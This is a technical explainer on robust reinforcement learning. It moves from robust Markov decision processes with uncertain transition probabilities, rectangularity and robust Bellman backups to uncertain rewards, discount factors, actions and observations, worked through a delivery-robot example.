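# Extending robust reinforcement learning from transition dynamics to rewards, observations and state representations

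## Robust Markov decision processes and why they began with transition probabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that manages inventory, learns from rewards how to act over many steps. It relies on a model of the agent's surroundings, which may be written by hand, fitted to data or built into a simulator, and is never exactly right. Robust reinforcement learning looks for ways of acting that still do well when the model is wrong. Most of its guarantees cover only errors in the probabilities of what happens next. Those guarantees depend on a particular mathematical structure, and any attempt to extend them to wrong rewards or wrong sensor readings has to start from it.

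### A robot with two states

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs). At each step, the agent in state $s$ picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The probabilities $P$ make up the transition dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ gives later rewards less weight, and a starting distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state.

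Suppose a delivery robot is either running or stuck, and can drive fast or slowly. It starts out running, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.8$.

| State | Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Fast | 12 | running 0.9, stuck 0.1 |
| Running | Slow | 9 | running 1 |
| Stuck | Fast | 0 | stuck 1 (the wheels spin) |
| Stuck | Slow | 0 | running 0.25, stuck 0.75 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, stationary and deterministic, names one action for each state. A stationary randomised policy attaches a lottery over actions to each state, and a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the value $v(s)$ of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. The values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman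 equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s:

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The robot's optimal value is 50 when running and 25 when stuck. Driving fast from the running state is worth $12 + 0.8\,(0.9\times 50 + 0.1\times 25) = 50$, and driving slowly is worth $9 + 0.8\times 50 = 49$. A stuck robot gets 25 from the slow action and only 20 from the fast one. Under the best policy, the robot therefore drives fast until it gets stuck, then slowly until it is free. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a single stationary deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Robust versions of the problem do not always have such a policy.

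### The worst model in a set

The figure of 0.1 for getting stuck has to come from somewhere. Suppose it rests on a few dozen trips, and the true chance could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The table is then the nominal model, the best single estimate, and the range around it gives an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of models for which the policy must be prepared. A robust MDP asks for

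$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy $\pi$. Most authors picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the least favourable model in the set. In the worst case, the robot's chance of getting stuck when it drives fast is 0.2, and the value of driving fast falls from 50 to about 42.9. Driving slowly yields 45 regardless of that chance, so the robust policy drives slowly. Compared with driving fast, it yields 5 points less if the estimate is right and about 2 more in the worst case.

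The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the uncertainty set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (working paper 2010, published 2013), Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem build the set from an observed history so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. The policy then achieves at least its robust value with that confidence. Higher confidence requires a larger set, which can lower the robust value but never raise it.

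Whether the problem can be solved depends on how errors at different states and actions are related. An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the error at each state-action pair independently. The set is then a Cartesian product, $\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. It is s-rectangular if errors are independent between states but may depend on each other across actions within a state. The robot's set is (s,a)-rectangular because only one row of the table is uncertain. It would not be rectangular if a single unknown, such as the amount of mud on the floor, determined both the chance of getting stuck and the chance of getting free.

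The agent can secure a higher worst-case return when the uncertain transition probabilities of different actions are linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues that shares its main title with the two works above, gives an example with one decision and two prizes, 50 and 100. Action $a$ leads to the smaller prize with probability $x$, action $b$ leads to the larger prize with the same probability, and $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. An adversary who sees the action first sets $x=0.9$ against $a$ and $x=0.1$ against $b$, so the agent averages only 55 with either action. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary in effect has this advantage. If the adversary must fix one $x$ for both actions, the agent can choose between them by tossing a coin and average 75, whatever $x$ is. This is why s-rectangular problems may require randomised policies, while a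 deterministic policy always suffices in the (s,a)-rectangular case.

### One robust backup, with numbers

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the robust Bellman operator $T$ takes a list of values $v$ and returns a new one:

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

The equation differs from the ordinary one only by its inner minimum. In the s-rectangular case, the maximum is over probability distributions on actions, and the adversary responds to the whole distribution with a single choice of $\mathcal{P}_s$.

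Suppose we apply $T$ once to the nominal values, 50 for running and 25 for stuck. For the fast action, the adversary spreads probability over the two next states to make the average value as low as possible. Suilen and colleagues describe a greedy method for sets that consist of intervals. It gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the states in order of value, lowest first, filling each up to its upper bound. Here running has the bounds 0.8 and 1 and stuck has 0 and 0.2, so the remaining 0.2 all goes to stuck. The fast action is now worth $12+0.8\,(0.8\times 50+0.2\times 25)=48$. The slow action is still worth 49, so after one backup the best action in the running state switches from fast to slow, and the value there becomes 49.

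Repeating the step makes the values converge to 45 and 22.5. Convergence is guaranteed because $T$ is a contraction. Suppose two lists of values differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action and fixed probabilities, their weighted averages also differ by at most $d$, since the weights add up to one. The discount shrinks this gap to at most $\gamma d$, and taking the worst case over $p$ and then the best over $a$ cannot widen it. So each application of $T$ multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, and there is exactly one fixed point. For the robot, the largest error falls from 5 to 4 to 3.2.

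Grand-Clément points out that this argument doesn't use rectangularity. For any compact set of models, one can define the operator by taking the worst case separately in each state, and the values will converge. Rectangularity ensures that these separate worst cases together form a single model in the set, so that the fixed point is the best robust value any policy can achieve. Without it, the worst cases in different states may be incompatible, and the fixed point may be only a pessimistic lower bound on that value.

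The adversary may have to choose one model and keep it, or may be free to choose a new one at every step. Statistical confidence regions fit the first version, and dynamic programming solves the second. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), showed that with discounting and an infinite horizon the two versions give the same answer for the kind of set they studied. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, obtained a similar equivalence for stationary policies. A designer can therefore estimate one fixed set of probabilities and still use dynamic programming.

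### What goes wrong without rectangularity

In general, finding the worst case for even one fixed policy is computationally intractable. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, starts from the classic problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads between towns allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state with a single action, and the reward is 1 in the home town and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains all transition matrices that use only existing roads and whose rows and columns each sum to one. The column condition links the transition probabilities from different towns, so the set is not rectangular.

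The adversary tries to keep the traveller away from home. The condition on columns limits the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of towns, so the expected return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$. The adversary reaches that floor only if the traveller comes home after exactly $n$ steps every time, which requires a full round trip. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle, even though there is no policy to choose here. The puzzle is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would yield one for a huge class of problems widely believed to have none.

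Stationary policies may also no longer be optimal. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has a fork with two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1, the other to a bad state worth 0, and both states lead back to the fork. The uncertainty set contains two models, which differ in which action is the good one. The best stationary policy chooses between the actions with equal probability at every visit. A policy with memory can choose at random on the first visit, then use the resulting state to identify the good action and take it on every later visit. At $\gamma=0.8$, the stationary policy guarantees a return of 1.11 and the policy with memory guarantees 1.82.

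This set is s-rectangular but not convex, since it contains none of the models between its two extremes. The theorem behind s-rectangular methods needs both conditions. If the set is compact, convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting point. The same result holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets even without convexity, though Suilen and colleagues list policy evaluation over nonconvex sets as NP-hard in general, because the inner minimum may be hard to find.

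### Which sets remain tractable

Work since 2024 has distinguished more precisely between robust MDPs that are easy to solve and those that are hard, and some of it has sped up algorithms for the rectangular class. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) considers sets in which the errors for all actions in a state share one budget. It reduces the robust backup to a few simple projection problems. The resulting algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for an ordinary MDP.

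Rectangularity makes dynamic programming valid, but how hard exact computation is also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set at each state-action pair. A common choice bounds the distance from the nominal probabilities in an $L_p$ norm. $L_1$ adds up the absolute errors, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ takes the largest single error. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proved that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, is strongly polynomial for (s,a)-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets at a fixed discount factor. This means the number of arithmetic steps is polynomial in the size of the problem, regardless of how many digits the inputs have. A few months later, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri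 and Chatterjee, 2026) gave strongly polynomial bounds for evaluating a policy under both $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets, and hardness results for the other integer values of $p$.

Ho and colleagues credit Grand-Clément and co-authors with a 2024 proof that the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow dynamic programming for arbitrary rewards. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) identifies some exceptions, called "weakly" compatible sets, for which an (s,a)-rectangular substitute gives the right values, so the usual algorithms apply. Evaluating a policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, but *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that this hardness does not extend to non-rectangular sets with an $L_p$ bound.

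Whether a robust Markov decision process is tractable depends on both the set of models and the objective, and changing either can make it hard to solve. With only two candidate models, one can evaluate a policy by solving two systems of linear equations and keeping the lower value, but finding the best policy can still be hard, according to *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Another objective, minimax regret, minimises a policy's largest shortfall from the best policy over all models in the set. Many people find it less pessimistic than the plain worst case, but *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that minimising this regret is NP-hard even under (s,a)-rectangularity.

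### Why the dynamics came first

Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace robust Markov decision processes to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. They write that early models confined the transition probabilities to polytopes, regions with flat sides, which required a lot of computation and were often too pessimistic. The current theory dates from the early 2000s, when Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, arrived at much the same recursion.

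Robust Markov decision processes began with a statistical problem. Transition probabilities are usually estimated from finite data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to the estimates. A shop, for example, knows the price it charges but can only guess at demand. A confidence region around the estimated probabilities also provided a natural uncertainty set, while rewards written down by a designer had no such region. Reinforcement learning later added a second source of error, because a policy trained in one environment, often a simulator, is deployed in another where friction, wear or delays differ. These differences also appear as changes in the transition probabilities.

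Errors in the dynamics are also especially damaging. The fast policy would lose 2 points if the robot's chance of getting stuck were 0.2 for one step and 0.1 afterwards, but it loses about 7 if the chance is 0.2 throughout. Ou and Bi note that this kind of error persists over the whole planning period, and that choosing the policy that looks best tends to favor policies whose returns are overestimated. An error in the reward also adds up over time, but it doesn't change a given policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. The return is the sum of each pair's reward times this frequency. An error in the transition probabilities can change the frequencies themselves. Out of 5 discounted steps, the fast policy spends 4.17 running in the nominal model and 3.57 with the worse probability.

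The MDP formalism also takes the reward and the state as given. The reward function defines the goal, so calling it wrong requires some other standard, which the model doesn't include. The state is by definition what the agent sees. Dropping that assumption leads to partially observable MDPs, in which the agent gets only clues about the state. Suilen and colleagues note that finding optimal policies for these over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Uncertain transitions, by contrast, can be handled with little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui measured error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and reduced the adversary's problem to a search over a single number. This added only a logarithmic factor to the computation needed for ordinary dynamic programming.

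Researchers also considered uncertain rewards. In 2002, Iyengar's introduction already mentioned limited information about both the immediate reward and the next state. The model that follows lets the reward depend on the next state, so uncertainty about the next state also makes the reward uncertain, and then treats the reward function itself as certain "without loss of generality". Some formal definitions explicitly include uncertain rewards, such as the one in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which contains a set of reward functions as well as a set of transition probabilities. In *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a popular algorithm for continuous control, Cui, Zhou and colleagues list rewards among the things that may differ after deployment, but hold the reward fixed because "the analysis and algorithm design for reward perturbations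 are similar". Grand-Clément calls uncertain rewards "somewhat easier" and postpones them to a late chapter.

The simplest reward errors can be handled much like transition errors. If the reward for a fast trip is between 11 and 13, independently of everything else, the robust backup uses 11 and is otherwise unchanged. Some reward errors can even be rewritten as transition errors. The two kinds of error are less alike when errors in different rewards depend on each other. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) combines a finite (s,a)-rectangular set of transitions with a finite list of possible cost functions, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each cost function represents one clause of a logical formula and has its own worst-case transitions, so choosing a cost function also determines the transition model. Finding even a nearly optimal policy is then NP-hard, although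 the transition set on its own is of the easiest kind.

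## Deciding what may be wrong and whether it can be rewritten as a transition error

The delivery robot's designer may be unsure of more than the robot's chance of getting stuck. The reward table might ignore the damage that a fast trip does to the floor, the wheels might not turn at the speed the robot chose, and a flat battery might end the work early. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) frames such problems as finding the policy that does best when an uncertain quantity $U$ takes its worst value in a set. In the survey, $U$ can be the state the agent observes, its action, the reward function or the transition function. The table adds the starting state, the discount factor and the state representation, which is the set of features or abstract states that the agent's model maps the true state to.

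| Component | What may be wrong | What the agent still sees | Which reward scores the result | Data that could size the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The probabilities of the next state | The true state | The given reward | Counts of transitions where the policy will run; measured ranges of mass, friction and so on |
| Rewards | The number attached to a state and action | The true state, and sometimes a faulty reward signal | The true reward, which may differ from the one used in training | Repeated readings if the source is only noisy; the designer's own judgements if the source may be wrong |
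| Observations | The reading, while the true state stays put | A reading somewhere near the true state | The given reward at the true state | Sensor readings paired with an accurate reference measurement |
| Representation | The map from true states to features | Only the features | The given reward at the true state | Held-out trips showing how differently true states with the same features behave |
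| Actions | The action that reaches the environment | The true state | The given reward for the action carried out | Logs of commanded and executed actions |
| Starting state | The distribution of the first state | The true state, including the first | The given reward | Records of where deployments begin |
| Discount factor | The weight on later rewards, or the chance that the task ends | The true state | The given reward, with the true weights | Task durations if it is a chance of ending; stated preferences if it is a taste for earlier rewards |

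### What data can and cannot bound

For transitions, we can choose the size of the uncertainty set largely by counting outcomes. If the robot got stuck on about a tenth of 36 fast trips, the standard error of that estimate is $\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9/36}=0.05$. Two standard errors on either side give roughly the range from 0 to 0.2 used earlier. After 3,600 trips the range would be 0.09 to 0.11.

The trips must come from the place where the robot will work. A million simulated trips would give a precise estimate of the simulator's probabilities but wouldn't show how far they are from the real ones. Cui and colleagues, for example, use a fixed dataset from the training environment to fit a network that generates plausible next states. They then assume that the deployment probabilities lie within a chosen Kullback–Leibler distance of the nominal ones. The data determine the nominal probabilities,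 but someone still has to choose the distance.

Reward samples can bound the error in the reward if their source is noisy but right on average. If the source is wrong on average, they contain no information about the intended reward, the one by which the designer would judge the outcome. Suppose the source gives a reward of 12 for a fast trip, but the designer, on seeing the scratched floor, would have given it 5. The logged average is 12 after 36 trips and still 12 after 3,600, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. To learn about the intended reward, the designer would have to score some trips by hand or compare pairs of them, and even that helps only as far as those judgements are reliable.

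Without suitable data, the size of the set is a guess. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) defines sets over physical parameters such as friction, and warns that a large set can make the policy too cautious while a small one can leave it exposed. It proposes letting a parameter vary more if the value of the next state is more sensitive to it. In the paper's example, a particle moves towards a target with a friction coefficient of 1 in each direction. At one position the sensitivities are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so a circle of possible errors becomes an ellipse, wider along the first direction. The method protects against the errors that would do the most harm, but it provides no evidence about which errors are likely, and the overall scale of the ellipse still has to be chosen.

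### Rewards, starting states and discount factors

If an error can be rewritten as a transition error, we can use the robust Bellman equation and its algorithms. They give the right answer when the resulting uncertainty set is rectangular.

To rewrite an uncertain reward, let the next state carry a record of what the agent has just earned. A state becomes a pair $(s,y)$, where $y$ is the last reward. If $\rho_{s,a}$ is the uncertain distribution of the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the new transition probabilities are

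$$\tilde P\big((s',y')\mid (s,y),a\big)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho_{s,a}(y').$$

The new reward function returns $y'$ on arrival in $(s',y')$. Because $y'$ is a coordinate of the new state, the function is known exactly, and all the uncertainty is now in $\tilde P$. The robust backup still uses the lowest reward in the set. If the reward for a fast trip may be as low as 11, the robot's value when running falls from 50 to 45.8. Driving fast is still slightly better than driving slowly, which yields 45.

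Each original pair $(s,a)$ now has one copy for every $y$, and all the copies share the same $\rho_{s,a}$. This strictly breaks rectangularity, but it does no harm, because a reward already received has no effect on what follows, so the worst case is the same in every copy. Links between different original pairs are more serious. If one unknown electricity price lowers the reward of every action, the corresponding rows of $\tilde P$ change together, and rewriting the set does not make it rectangular.

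The rewriting also lets the agent see $y$. This gives it no advantage when the errors are independent, but when they come from a shared electricity price, a policy with memory could infer the price from its first few rewards and adapt. That is legitimate only if the agent observes the reward it is evaluated on. If the intended reward differs from the recorded one, $y$ is hidden and the rewritten problem is partially observable.

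An uncertain starting state is easier to handle. Add a dummy state $s_\bot$ with a single action and no reward, from which the process moves to state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$. The set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible starting distributions becomes the uncertainty set for this one row, and the value of the dummy state is

$$v(s_\bot)=\gamma\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s).$$

Dividing the value by $\gamma$ cancels the discount from the extra step. If the other rows form an (s,a)-rectangular set and do not depend on $\mu$, the enlarged set is also (s,a)-rectangular, whatever the shape of $\mathcal{M}$. The best policy doesn't change, because under rectangularity a single policy is best from every state. If the probability that the robot starts out stuck can be as high as 0.2, its guaranteed value under the nominal transitions falls from 50 to 45, but it should drive as before.

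For the discount factor, the rewriting uses an old equivalence. Weighting the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ gives the same expected total as leaving rewards unweighted and ending the process with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. Suppose $\gamma$ lies between $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}<1$. Keep $\gamma_{\max}$ as the official discount factor, add an absorbing end state with no further reward, and let the process survive each step with probability $\kappa=\gamma/\gamma_{\max}$:

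$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\kappa\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad \tilde P(\text{end}\mid s,a)=1-\kappa.$$

The effective discount is $\gamma_{\max}\kappa=\gamma$, as required. But the same unknown $\kappa$ appears in every row, so the set is not rectangular. A robust backup treats the rows as independent, which in effect allows a different discount factor at each state and action.

This makes no difference if no reward is negative. Ending early then never helps the agent, so the adversary picks the lowest survival chance everywhere, which amounts to a single value of $\gamma$. With rewards of both signs, the backup can be too pessimistic. Suppose a plan gives a reward of 0 now, $-10$ after one step and 10 after two, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.9. Under any single discount factor, the plan is worth at least $-2.5$. The backup discounts the later gain at 0.5 and the resulting net loss at 0.9, giving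 $0.9\,(-10+0.5\times 10)=-4.5$.

### When the chosen action is not the one carried out

The action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, for example when a motor slips or a person ignores an instruction. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) formalised two kinds of action error, each governed by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), an adversary chooses the action instead of the agent with probability $\alpha$ at each step, much like a sudden push. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the environment always receives $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $b$ is the adversary's. This requires continuous actions, such as motor torques, and resembles a constant interfering force, such as the drag of extra weight.

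The probabilistic version can be rewritten directly. If the adversary picks action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\bar\pi(b\mid s)$, the row for the agent's action $a$ becomes a mixture of existing rows:

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b).$$

The reward mixes in the same way. Since $\bar\pi$ depends on the state but not on $a$, the rows for all actions in a state move together, and the set is s-rectangular. Problems of this kind can require a randomised policy, but here the adversary's contribution is the same whatever the agent does. With $q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$, the robust backup splits into two parts:

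$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b q(s,b).$$

Tessler and colleagues prove that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal and that the order in which the two players commit to their policies does not matter.

For the delivery robot with $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary does the most harm by driving slowly in the running state and spinning the wheels in the stuck state. The value of running falls only from 50 to 49.2, and driving fast remains best. Yet the robust policy was to drive slowly when the chance of getting stuck could be as high as 0.2. No choice of $\alpha$ can represent that error, because no action in the running state has more than a 0.1 chance of getting the robot stuck, and so no mixture of their rows does either. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that needing only one number instead of a full uncertainty set is both the appeal of their approach and its limitation.

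Their algorithm for the PR-MDP first fixes the adversary and finds the agent's best policy with any ordinary MDP solver. It then switches the adversary to the policy that looks most damaging one step ahead, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$. A softer variant moves the adversary only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the new policy, which raises this bound to $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With $\gamma=0.8$ and $\eta=0.5$, the bound is 0.9 instead of 0.8.

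The noisy version is harder because the blend depends on both actions. Suppose actions lie between $-1$ and 1, $\alpha$ is one half, and the one-step reward is the square of the blended action. If the agent commits to any fixed $a$, the adversary plays $-a$ and the reward is 0. If the agent instead plays $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, the expected reward is $(1+b^2)/4$, which is at least 0.25 for any adversary action $b$. When the problem is rewritten as a transition error, the uncertainty set is still rectangular by state, but deterministic policies no longer suffice, and updating the adversary means solving a small game in every state.

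Tessler and colleagues adapted the softer algorithm to neural networks and alternately trained an agent and an adversary on simulated robots. The networks represented deterministic policies, so the method was a heuristic for the NR-MDP. They tuned both versions on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and tested the policies with body masses that did not occur in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, while the noisy version showed no clear pattern. With the same settings, both beat the baseline on most other robots, even without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than the baseline at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task. Giving the adversary more updates relative to the agent also hurt performance, although in theory the order of optimisation should not matter for the PR-MDP.

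Later work has focused on the adversary's strength. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained NR-MDP policies with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$. The stronger adversary clearly reduced returns in the training environment for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, but in most tasks it made the policy less sensitive to changes in mass and similar parameters. Their own method adjusts the adversary's strength during training according to how far its action is from the agent's.

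Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, replace the blend with an added error $\delta$, no component of which may exceed $\epsilon$. Logs of commanded and executed torques could set this bound directly, which is harder to do for $\alpha$. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, they use the operator

$$(\tilde T^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

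The paper proves that the operator is a contraction and that alternating it with policy improvement converges to the optimal policy. In practice, a neural network estimates $Q$ and a few gradient steps search for the worst $\delta$, so there is no separate adversary to train.

Nie and colleagues compared their method with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and with whichever of Tessler and colleagues' two methods did better in each test. On the four-legged Ant, the return without an attack was 5,548 for TD3, 705 for the older method and 6,228 for the new one. Under the strongest attack, the returns were 719, 56 and 2,853. On the two-legged Walker2d, the older method beat TD3 under the strongest attack, 1,070 to 740, but its return without an attack was a third lower than TD3's. Tessler and colleagues had mostly seen gains in undisturbed environments, so differences in tuning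 may explain part of this result.

The original NR-MDP formulation is still in use. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a framework for simulating public policy, uses it to model people who defy a lockdown or refuse a vaccine. The measure carried out is then a blend of the government's choice and its opposite. The framework trains its policies with neural networks, and the paper notes that no theoretical bounds apply in that case.

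### Replacing a dynamics error with a shifted state

Researchers have also moved in the opposite direction and replaced transition errors with something simpler. Kuang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that any error in the dynamics affects the agent by changing which state comes next. Their state-conservative MDP draws a next state $\tilde s$ from the nominal model and lets an adversary move it by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. For a fixed policy, the backup is

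$$(T_\epsilon v)(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\min_{d(s',\tilde s)\le\epsilon}v(s')\Big]\Big],$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal model and $d$ measures distance between states. The search is now over nearby states instead of over probability distributions, which is a great simplification when states are continuous. The adversary really does move the robot. The agent sees the new state correctly and acts on it, unlike an agent with a faulty sensor. Kuang and colleagues let the adversary shift the starting state as well, so their objective also covers a small error there.

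The operator for evaluating a policy is a contraction. The new problem matches a robust MDP if every model in the set is deterministic and the set limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. With random transitions, the two can differ. Suppose a robot ends up one metre from a ledge with probability 0.1 and five metres away otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is half a metre. The robot never falls if the adversary may move each outcome by at most half a metre. But if the limit applies to the average distance, the adversary can push the one-metre outcome over the edge, because moving it one metre with probability 0.1 adds only 0.1 metres to the average. A guarantee against shifted states can therefore miss rare but large errors.

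To avoid searching for the worst state, Kuang and colleagues approximate its value by $v(s)-\epsilon\|\nabla v(s)\|_1$. The second term is a regulariser that penalises states where the value changes steeply. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the approximation becomes unreliable when $\epsilon$ is large or the value network is rough. Its algorithm, PPO-PGDLC, builds on the widely used policy-learning method PPO. It searches for the worst nearby state in ten gradient steps, and also penalises steep slopes in the value network so that a few spurious dips don't dominate the search.

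Chen and colleagues tested the policies on a grid of 121 simulated environments, with mass and friction scaled by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. On Ant with $\epsilon=0.003$, the new method averaged 6,985 in the nominal environment, against 6,340 for PPO. In the worst of the most heavily altered environments, it scored 4,223 against 4,005. With $\epsilon=0.01$, its nominal score fell to 3,076, and the two versions without the slope penalty fell below 200. The radius is a distance between states, so a known range of masses does not translate directly into a value of $\epsilon$. One could instead record how far the simulator's predicted next state is from the measured one.

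The same study trained a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to trot and bound. The state vector included velocity commands, previous actions and a clock signal, which no change in mass or friction could alter, so the adversary was not allowed to change them. In simulation, with four levels of disturbance for each gait, the new method beat PPO in seven of eight comparisons, though the best penalty weight differed between trotting and bounding. When the real robot carried 2 or 4 kilograms, the new method moved it more smoothly than PPO did in all six tests and followed the commanded speed more closely in three.

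### How much the rewritings settle

Authors disagree about how much the theory of transition errors already covers. Iyengar treats reward errors as needing little separate analysis, as do Cui and colleagues. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* puts designs for transition and reward errors in one category, and action errors and observation errors each in a separate one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets only the transitions vary and keeps the reward and discount factor the same as in an ordinary MDP.

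Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, distinguish observation errors from errors in transitions, actions and rewards, because a faulty reading leaves the true state unchanged. They show that with observation errors there may be no policy that is best from every state, whereas rectangular robust MDPs have one. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, argue that such a policy does exist if no permitted misreading changes the best action, though they find that practical training methods often fail to reach it.

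These positions are compatible. The claim about rewards concerns how to calculate a worst case, and it is correct when the errors are independent and their bounds are given. It doesn't help a designer who has no evidence about the intended reward. The claim about observations concerns the structure of the problem. An action error in a given state can be rewritten as a change to that state's transition probabilities, but the harm from misreading a state depends on what the policy would do in some other state. Xu and colleagues' common formula covers all these cases only because it doesn't specify how the uncertain quantity affects the return.

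### Worst-case return or minimax regret

The designer must also choose a criterion, and different criteria can favor different options. Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 per step from now on, option B gives a single reward of 40 after ten steps, and the discount factor lies between 0.95 and 0.99. Option A is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and option B is worth $40\gamma^{10}$.

| | $\gamma=0.95$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | Worst return | Largest shortfall |
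|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 | 3.9 |
| B | 23.9 | 36.2 | 23.9 | 63.8 |

B has the higher worst-case return, 23.9 compared with 20 for A. But A is the better choice under minimax regret, because it never falls more than 3.9 short of B, while B falls 63.8 short of A at a discount factor of 0.99. A is better for every discount factor above about 0.964, which is most of the range. Choosing A with probability 0.94 and B otherwise would reduce the largest expected shortfall slightly, to 3.7.

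Worst-case return suits a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum, for instance to cover a fixed bill, while regret suits one who would be blamed for missing an opportunity. No reward here is negative, so the termination rewriting gives the worst-case return by ordinary robust backups. Regret is harder to compute because the policy and its benchmark must share one discount factor throughout, and treating the rows as independent lets the factor differ between rows.

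Several policies may also tie for the best worst-case return. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that tied policies can still perform differently when the environment is not adversarial, and proposes a way to break ties that adds little computation to standard robust value iteration.

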